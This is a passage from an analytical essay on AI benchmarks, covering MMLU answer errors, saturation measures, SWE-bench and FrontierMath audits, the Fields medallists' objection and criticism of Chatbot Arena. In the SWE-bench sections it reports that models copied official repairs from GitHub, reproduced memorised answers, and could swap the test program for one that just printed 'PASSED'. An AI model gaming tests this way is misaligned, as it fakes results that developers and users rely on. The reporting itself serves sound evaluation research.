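An official who knew nothing about acoustics could see that an error rate had fallen and cite it to defend a grant. Orr and Kang, like Campolo, draw on Porter's work on the Army engineers to argue that the numbers appealed to funders and researchers because they let the two groups work together despite distrusting each other. Neither side liked the arrangement at first. Some officials said that no amount of measuring would turn water into gasoline, and researchers complained of being back in first grade. But laboratories were soon testing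 their systems every hour, and some joined the evaluations without DARPA money. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo quotes, compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game.

Historians differ on how the early tests affected AI as a whole. Orr and Kang credit the framework with restoring trust and funding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, helped cause a slump because the most advanced AI systems couldn't beat "dumb" statistical methods. Both accounts may be right if the tests moved support from systems that relied on expert knowledge to statistical ones.

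### A million-dollar prize and a million images

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%. It released 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and kept about three million others for testing. The measure was the root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²],

where rᵢ is the number of stars a customer gave a film and r̂ᵢ is the prediction. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525 stars, so contestants needed 0.8572. More than 50,000 people took part, and they could follow their positions on a public leaderboard. In 2009 two teams finished with identical errors of 0.8567, and the prize went to the one that had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

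Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of running it. They had, however, adopted two algorithms from an earlier entry. The leaderboard correctly showed which entry best predicted customers' star ratings, but those ratings were becoming less important to Netflix. It had begun streaming films in 2007, and data on what customers watched was now more useful to it.

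ImageNet had a lasting influence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues assembled this collection of photographs with the help of paid online workers. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train programs to label images. A program's answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks. The contest ended in 2017, when the best error rate was below 3%.

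ImageNet supports Campolo's argument that benchmarks quiet theoretical disputes. AI researchers who wrote explicit rules had been in conflict for decades with those who trained neural networks. If both sides accept a test, they can work on raising the same score without agreeing on what intelligence is. The 2012 contest gave vision researchers a good practical reason to change methods. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of why large neural networks worked so well on new images, but researchers could win without one. The drawback is that a question may stay open because answering it wouldn't raise anyone's score.

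Campolo offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. He also points out that benchmark results can't explain why researchers chose that benchmark, and later disputes have often been about that choice. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object to treating ImageNet as a measure of visual understanding, or GLUE, a set of nine language tasks from 2018, as a measure of general language understanding. They compare these tests to a museum in a children's book that claims to exhibit everything in the world. Any test contains particular examples that somebody picked, so its construct validity suffers when people treat the score as a measure of general ability. They accept that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes.

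### The life of MMLU

Models passed GLUE's estimate of human performance in about a year. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a much broader test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Its 14,042 multiple-choice questions, which students collected from free online sources, cover 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks's team estimated that experts would score about 90%.

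DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% on MMLU at the end of 2021, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. That December Google announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the first score above the estimated score for human experts. Google had the model answer each question 32 times and used the majority answer when enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual procedure, in which the model sees five solved examples and answers once, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Orr and Kang see the launch as an example of using exams written for people to make a product look powerful. By then heads of technology companies were quoting their MMLU scores to shareholders.

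Many of the questions were also faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, looking for unclear wording, questions with no correct option or more than one, and mistakes in the answer key. Weighting the subjects by size, the team estimated that 6.49% of the whole test, or roughly 900 questions, was faulty. In virology, the experts found errors in 57 of the 100 questions, often because someone had miscopied the answers from a textbook.

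These errors put a ceiling on honest scores. If a share q of the questions is faulty, and a perfectly informed model matches the official answer on a share g of those, its score is

(1 − q) + q × g.

If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is 93.5% for a model that never matches the faulty answers and 95.1% for one that matches a quarter of them, as it would by guessing. OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% in late 2024, so hardly any room for improvement remained. A model that scored far above the ceiling would probably have memorised the answer key. Gema and colleagues found a hint of this in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

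The team also reported that removing faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to a tie for first. However, only 43 sound questions were left in that sample, so the models tied for first, at 93%, had answered one more question correctly than those in fifth place, at 91%. The faults affect scores considerably, but this evidence is too weak to show that they changed the order of the leading models on the full test.

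The corrected sample, MMLU-Redux, is now a benchmark too, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have reported results on it. Other researchers published MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and up to ten options, and OpenAI had the original translated into 14 languages as MMMLU. MMLU itself faded from the leading companies' announcements without anyone setting a date to retire it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranked benchmarks by how widely developers featured them in 2025. MMLU came 35th among closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service. It came first among fully open-source models, whose developers publish their data and code along with the model. These models were generally weaker, so the old test could still separate them.

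### How worn the tests are

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. They took most of them from developers' reports, requiring that a benchmark appear in at least five. For each benchmark they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was large relative to the likely error:

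SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²).

Here n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The formula gives an error of 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The team counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

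The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual formula for sampling error. The standard formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of that number so that a few enormous tests wouldn't dominate the results. In effect they treated the 500 mathematics problems as about 22. With the standard formula, that test's error would be 0.7 points and its index 0.14, which they would class as low. When they checked the effect of their choice across all 60 benchmarks, the order from least to most saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The results are therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

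The index also can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one where they are all stuck. LiveBench, whose owners regularly update its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%. The team calls this stagnation, and better models could spread the scores out again.

Benchmarks seem to wear out early. Of those less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In an analysis of all the properties together, age and the number of questions predicted saturation best. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because having more questions lowers the saturation index even if the scores stay the same.

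Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Secrecy mainly protects against memorised answers. A model that has learned to solve the problems will saturate a secret test too, though its score will at least be believable. Benchmarks written or selected by experts held up better than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age overall, so the team couldn't fully separate the effects of expertise and age. The team cited ARC-AGI as an example of durability, but models have since saturated its third version, so expert work seems only to delay saturation.

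David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, in November 2023. People with or studying for doctorates wrote the questions. Other experts in the same subject then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web for as long as they liked. The experts got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 38.8% on Diamond when GPQA was published. Two years later, the best score that Akhtar and colleagues recorded was 87.7%.

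Even then, GPQA Diamond was the benchmark that developers of closed models featured most widely. The top five models were 4.8 points apart, but with so few questions the standard error of such a gap is about 3.5 points, so the scores barely distinguished them. The benchmark probably stayed popular because a company looks evasive if it omits a score that all its rivals have quoted. Rein's team had instead wanted difficult questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

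### Who picks the tests

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek studied 139 model releases in 2025 by eleven developers, seven Western and four Chinese. They recorded 231 benchmarks mentioned in the launch announcements. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The most popular test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in just under half of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding, while others listed it under reasoning or cost-efficiency.

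The first two percentages may overstate how hard it was to compare models. They count each benchmark once, however many developers reported it, so a long list of rarely used tests can exist alongside a small core that most developers report. The releases also included models that generate images, audio or video, which need specialised tests. But buyers often had no shared result for comparing two models on anything outside that core.

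Companies increasingly write the tests too. Across all benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. Among benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among the new ones that Western developers featured, industry's share was 64.5%. Baack and colleagues looked at announcements from only one year, so these figures compare new benchmarks with older ones still in use and don't track the shares over time. They also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. This is a form of capture, though rivals can decline to use those tests.

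### Marketing devices or repairable instruments

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in launch announcements work more as "flexible narrative devices" for presenting progress than as measuring tools. Part of their evidence is that criticism had little effect. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came after that report. The study covers what companies published, so it can't establish their reasons. A company might drop an old test because dropping it suits the marketing, or because every model now scores 95%.

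*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from about 100 studies published between 2014 and 2024. It describes benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, with little reward for careful testing that might reveal weaknesses. One study it cites found that only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks came with the code needed to reproduce the results. In another, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. Because Eriksson and colleagues selected papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, their review is a good catalogue of possible problems but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

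The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of this criticism but still defends benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, but they put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. The results should have become worthless, and Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains their success by arguing that models' rankings hold up even when their scores don't, as in Recht's experiment with ImageNet. He adds that models rank much the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet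 models on it from scratch, the ranking was again the same.

In those experiments, every model learned from the same training data. Developers train language models on different and mostly undisclosed text, so unequal preparation for a test can distort their ranking. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Benchmarks that had produced contradictory rankings agreed much more closely afterwards. The method requires training the models, which outsiders can easily do only when the developer has published them. The resulting ranking also reflects how good the models could become at a task, while most customers want to know how well they perform as released.

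Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding weaker models can change which model comes first. Suppose a ranking uses each model's average position across three tasks. Model A has positions 1, 1 and 2, averaging 1.33, while model B has 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, so its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this, but then a task with widely spread scores counts for more than one on which all models score about the same. In work published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt makes the more general point that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking becomes to irrelevant changes.

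Hardt is least confident about testing models with more knowledge than the people grading them. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, but such graders tend to score their own output too highly. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a sample of human grades. But when the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

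These repairs would help a tester who can run every model under the same conditions, as NIST did for DARPA. They would be less useful to someone comparing two launch announcements, because if the companies reported no test in common, there is no ranking to preserve when the test changes.

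## How coding and mathematics tests replaced one another

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI companies reported results on a few shared coding and mathematics tests. Few of these tests stayed useful for much more than two years. OpenAI twice told the industry to stop relying on a coding test, although its own models were competing on it. Epoch AI made a similar announcement about a mathematics test that it ran and OpenAI had paid for.

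### SWE-bench and its verified subset

Researchers at Princeton published SWE-bench in October 2023 to test whether models could repair real software. They took the tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. Each task combines a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the change that human programmers made to resolve it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the change, and writes its own repair. A program then runs a set of tests, some of which the old code failed and some of which it passed. The model gets credit only if its repaired code passes them all. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the best score at launch was 1.96%.

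Models failed some SWE-bench tasks because vague issue reports and overly specific tests made those tasks almost impossible. OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Other companies adopted this subset, and model launch announcements routinely included a score on it.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers had examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%).

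The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one task the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the problem report, so a correct repair with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the report. One report described a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

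The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 tasks because the engineers examined only tasks that were difficult for o3. If the engineers were right, the 16% is a minimum for the whole set. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of automated judges to check all 500 tasks for tests that required more than the report specified. The panel flagged 23% of the tasks but rated two thirds of those cases as mild.

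If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain why progress had slowed at about 81%. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the testing firm Vals AI had recorded a score of 97% and archived the benchmark as saturated. That model failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had faulted. It may have memorized the original repairs or guessed the expected names from the surrounding code, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

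### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI had evidence for the first of these explanations. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, required a setting named `edit_only` that the problem report did not specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

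OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official repair and 15 turns to draw out details. One judge model rated how much task-specific information the answers contained, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much. Gemini reproduced a problem report and its repair from little more than the task's ID. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

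These examples are good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the answers. They don't show how much this inflated the scores, because OpenAI published neither a count of the tasks each model had memorized nor an estimate of the points gained. The models could have learned the answers without training on the benchmark itself, because Django's public code contains the repairs and is useful for teaching a model to program.

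OpenAI had some authority to declare Verified finished because it had created the benchmark, and the evidence counted against its own models too. It also had a commercial motive, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. Competitors did not have to follow OpenAI's advice, and Anthropic continued to publish Verified scores. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the technical reports that seven companies had issued with 57 of their flagship models. The last report to include a Verified score appeared in April 2026, two months after OpenAI's withdrawal.

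### SWE-bench Pro lasts four and a half months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which the data company Scale AI had published in 2025. Its 731 public tasks came from 11 projects in several programming languages and often required changes to several files. To reduce contamination, Scale had chosen private code and code under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center added Pro to its public dashboard to inform discussions of AI safety.

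Models scored lower on the new test: Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro. *Vibe Coding* treats the difference as a sign of how inflated the Verified scores were. Inflation is only one possible reason, because Pro's tasks were also harder and many of them turned out to be faulty.

OpenAI published an audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of Pro.

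That 30% isn't comparable with the 16% for Verified, because the first audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with. The panel in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* applied one procedure to both benchmarks, which makes for a fairer comparison. It flagged 35% of Pro's tasks and 23% of Verified's, so Pro was probably worse in this respect than the test it replaced.

OpenAI had no successor to offer this time. It said only that it hoped experienced developers would write new tests from scratch, whereas SPEC's committee had its next suite ready before it retired the old one. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

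Scale AI repaired its benchmark instead of abandoning it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when the researchers blocked access to the site. Because the old grading software ran on the same machine the model had been using, a model could also replace the program that ran the tests with one that simply printed "PASSED".

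Scale's team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, which together made up 66% of the benchmark. When engineers rewrote an instruction that an audit had flagged, a colleague who had never seen the task or its solution wrote a fix from the new text, and Scale kept the revision only if the fix passed the tests. The 66% isn't the share of tasks with wrong results, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop a program from running irrelevant tests.

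Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remained, so the repaired test was already saturated for the best models when it came out in October 2026. It was still useful for choosing among cheaper models, since the weakest of the 11 systems scored 87.2%. Scale also set aside 51 hard tasks, on which scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, with the top system failing only one task.

### Saturated tasks or saturated scoring

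All these replacements kept the same scoring rule, in which a repair either passes or fails. Dong and colleagues argue that much apparent saturation comes from this rule, and that harder tasks are often the wrong remedy. Frequent replacement also makes progress harder to track. In the reports they examined, only about a third of a model's results on tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could be compared with those of the same company's previous flagship.

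ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which a better solution is always possible. When models were scored by contest performance, the top ten fell into three groups that differed by more than chance. When the same attempts were rescored as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten became statistically indistinguishable. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median human, but the pass-or-fail scores did not record by how much.

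Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's result helped a little with newer models, but it gave 89% of older ones a score of zero on every problem. Dong and colleagues propose graded credit instead:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

where J is the measured result, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a human reference. They set negative scores to 0 and cap the score at 3 so that no single task dominates. Suppose an expert makes a program 4 times faster than the baseline and a model makes it 16 times faster. The expert scores 1 and the model scores log 16 / log 4 = 2, whereas pass/fail scoring would rate them equally.

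Some tests already collect the necessary data. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, 18 of the 89 tasks measure a quantity such as running time, compare it with a threshold and discard the measurement. On one of these tasks, three models passed every time, but one achieved a typical speed-up of 10.9 times and the other two only 1.3 times.

This remedy would do little for SWE-bench, however. Dong and colleagues sampled 30 tasks from Verified and found none that measured a quantity they could grade. SWE-bench's problems were that the models scored close together and the tests were unreliable. The top ten on the official leaderboard, which lacked the highest-scoring recent models, were within 3.6 points of one another, and no two differed significantly. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the repairs that the original tests had accepted from a typical agent.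 With the stricter results, the group that couldn't be separated from the leader shrank from 23 agents to five. Better grading thus made the results more informative without any new tasks, but it still couldn't reliably order neighbouring agents.

Graded credit can also make the leading models harder to tell apart. It did so on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scoring still separated them. The argument for graded credit is strongest for tests on which models regularly beat the human reference.

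### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath to resist saturation and contamination. More than 60 mathematicians helped write original problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the hardest ones to remain unsolved by AI for several years.

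On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. In a revision of its paper dated the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for the first time for supporting the benchmark. A contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025).

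Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems Epoch was still preparing as a separate check. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

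Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics on LessWrong replied that a company could benefit from the problems without training on them. It could run many experimental models on the test and keep whichever changes raised the score, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test finished models. Besiroglu thought AI companies themselves gain a lot from a test that their models haven't been trained on. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

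The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This model differed from the one in the December demonstration, so the gap between their scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for such gaps, including more computing time, better supporting software and a different selection of problems.

OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, owned most of the FrontierMath questions and decided when the public would learn of its role. This was a form of capture even if OpenAI kept its promise. FrontierMath still remained authoritative, probably because Epoch ran its own tests on every company's models and nobody else had an equally hard set of problems.

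### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best model solved about 5%. According to a page of sample problems, AI might not solve some of them for decades. OpenAI again provided the funding. It had the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, and Epoch withheld the solutions to the other 20. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

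FrontierMath's answer key was much less reliable than Epoch AI had believed. Epoch's early second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. OpenAI later found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to search for mistakes and asked mathematicians to check the suspected errors. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, affecting 42% in total. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43.

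Scores from before and after June 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test, but the corrections explain only part of the rise. Nineteen of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty. Even if the leading model of July 2025 had solved all 19 and wrongly received no credit, correct marking would have raised its score only to about 43%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems still unpublished.

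In September 2026 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch was well placed to make the declaration because it maintained the benchmark and had tested successive models on it. OpenAI, whose model was in the lead, had no reason to object and used the word "saturates" in its launch announcement.

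### Unsolved problems as the next measure

Epoch and OpenAI turned to problems that no human had solved. An open problem has no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question in algebra.

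Such announcements are hard to use as a measure of progress. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, summarise a lecture in which Tao objected that companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced new AI results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Ten successes in a thousand attempts would mean much less than ten in twenty. Companies also rarely reveal what an attempt cost or how much expert mathematicians helped, and a solution may draw heavily on published work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models seldom attempt the same problems.

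Their benchmark addresses most of these objections. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. Each model works alone, with $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. In the month after its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on another test of research mathematics and 3% on this one.

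Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a controlled test doesn't settle how much of a solution comes from published work. Their benchmark also can't yet rank most models, since four of the five scored zero. Once somebody publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may learn it in training, so the problem is no longer a fair test for them. Whoever maintains the list of problems then has to find a replacement, which may be easier or harder, and scores from different years become difficult to compare.

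### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of open problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can solve major problems. It came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught to students. Companies now rush to announce solutions, often without explaining the methods or crediting earlier work.

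The argument resembles Campbell's law. The medallists fear that if companies compete on the number of problems solved, mathematics will lose the slow work of explanation and training, much as the pupils in Texarkana lost teaching time. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

The most persuasive reply was *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), by Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist. Gowers agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a useful fact about sequences of powers. But he denies that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely to solve problems. He didn't want to tell this second group that their temperament was wrong.

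Gowers's reply weakens the claim that a solved problem is merely a proxy, but it doesn't remove the worry about students and explanation. Gowers also agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. How much the objection matters depends on what people want to measure. A correct proof shows that a model can prove the theorem, whether or not anybody learns from it. The number of solved problems is a much poorer guide to how far mathematics has advanced, because mathematical progress depends on what people can do with the results.

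Mathematicians relied on a similar count long before AI companies did. In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the researcher M. Levent Doğan points out that universities judge young mathematicians by their publication lists, and that departments count papers and citations. Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but thinks they missed a chance to ask their own institutions to stop rewarding output.

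## Ranking models by user votes

Chatbot Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer, whereas a coding or mathematics test needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and four other universities launched the website in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question or request, sees answers from two models labelled A and B, and can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the visitor votes, so a company's reputation shouldn't affect the vote.

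### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant, which puts them on the scale used for chess ratings. With R for the rating, the formula becomes

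P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 that a voter will prefer the higher-rated model. For a 50-point lead, the probability is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)) = 1/1.75, or 57%, so voters would still prefer the lower-rated model 43% of the time. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

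The method can compare two models that voters never saw side by side, provided both were compared with some of the same other models. It assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that voters keep asking for similar things. Critics later questioned both assumptions.

### Why the ranking gained authority

Arena grew popular while models were catching up with human experts on fixed exams such as MMLU. Its visitors write new questions every day, so there is no answer key to leak into training data. The questions can also change as people find new uses for the models. Anyone can understand the result, which is that people preferred one model to another without knowing which was which. In Porter's terms, a formula applied to strangers' votes is easy to defend to people who distrust both the companies and the experts.

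Others soon relied on the ranking. Baack and colleagues used it to help choose the developers whose launches they studied, and betting markets use it to settle contracts. Companies quoted their ratings when they released models. Meta's use of a rating in April 2025 started a dispute about whether the ranking deserved its standing.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed criticism of Arena. They disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They combined records of about two million votes with ranking data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public data left out unreleased models, so they also collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them.

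"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten, and no university laboratory had any. A company could look at the private scores and publish only the best variant. The counts depend on models identifying themselves correctly, which they don't always do.

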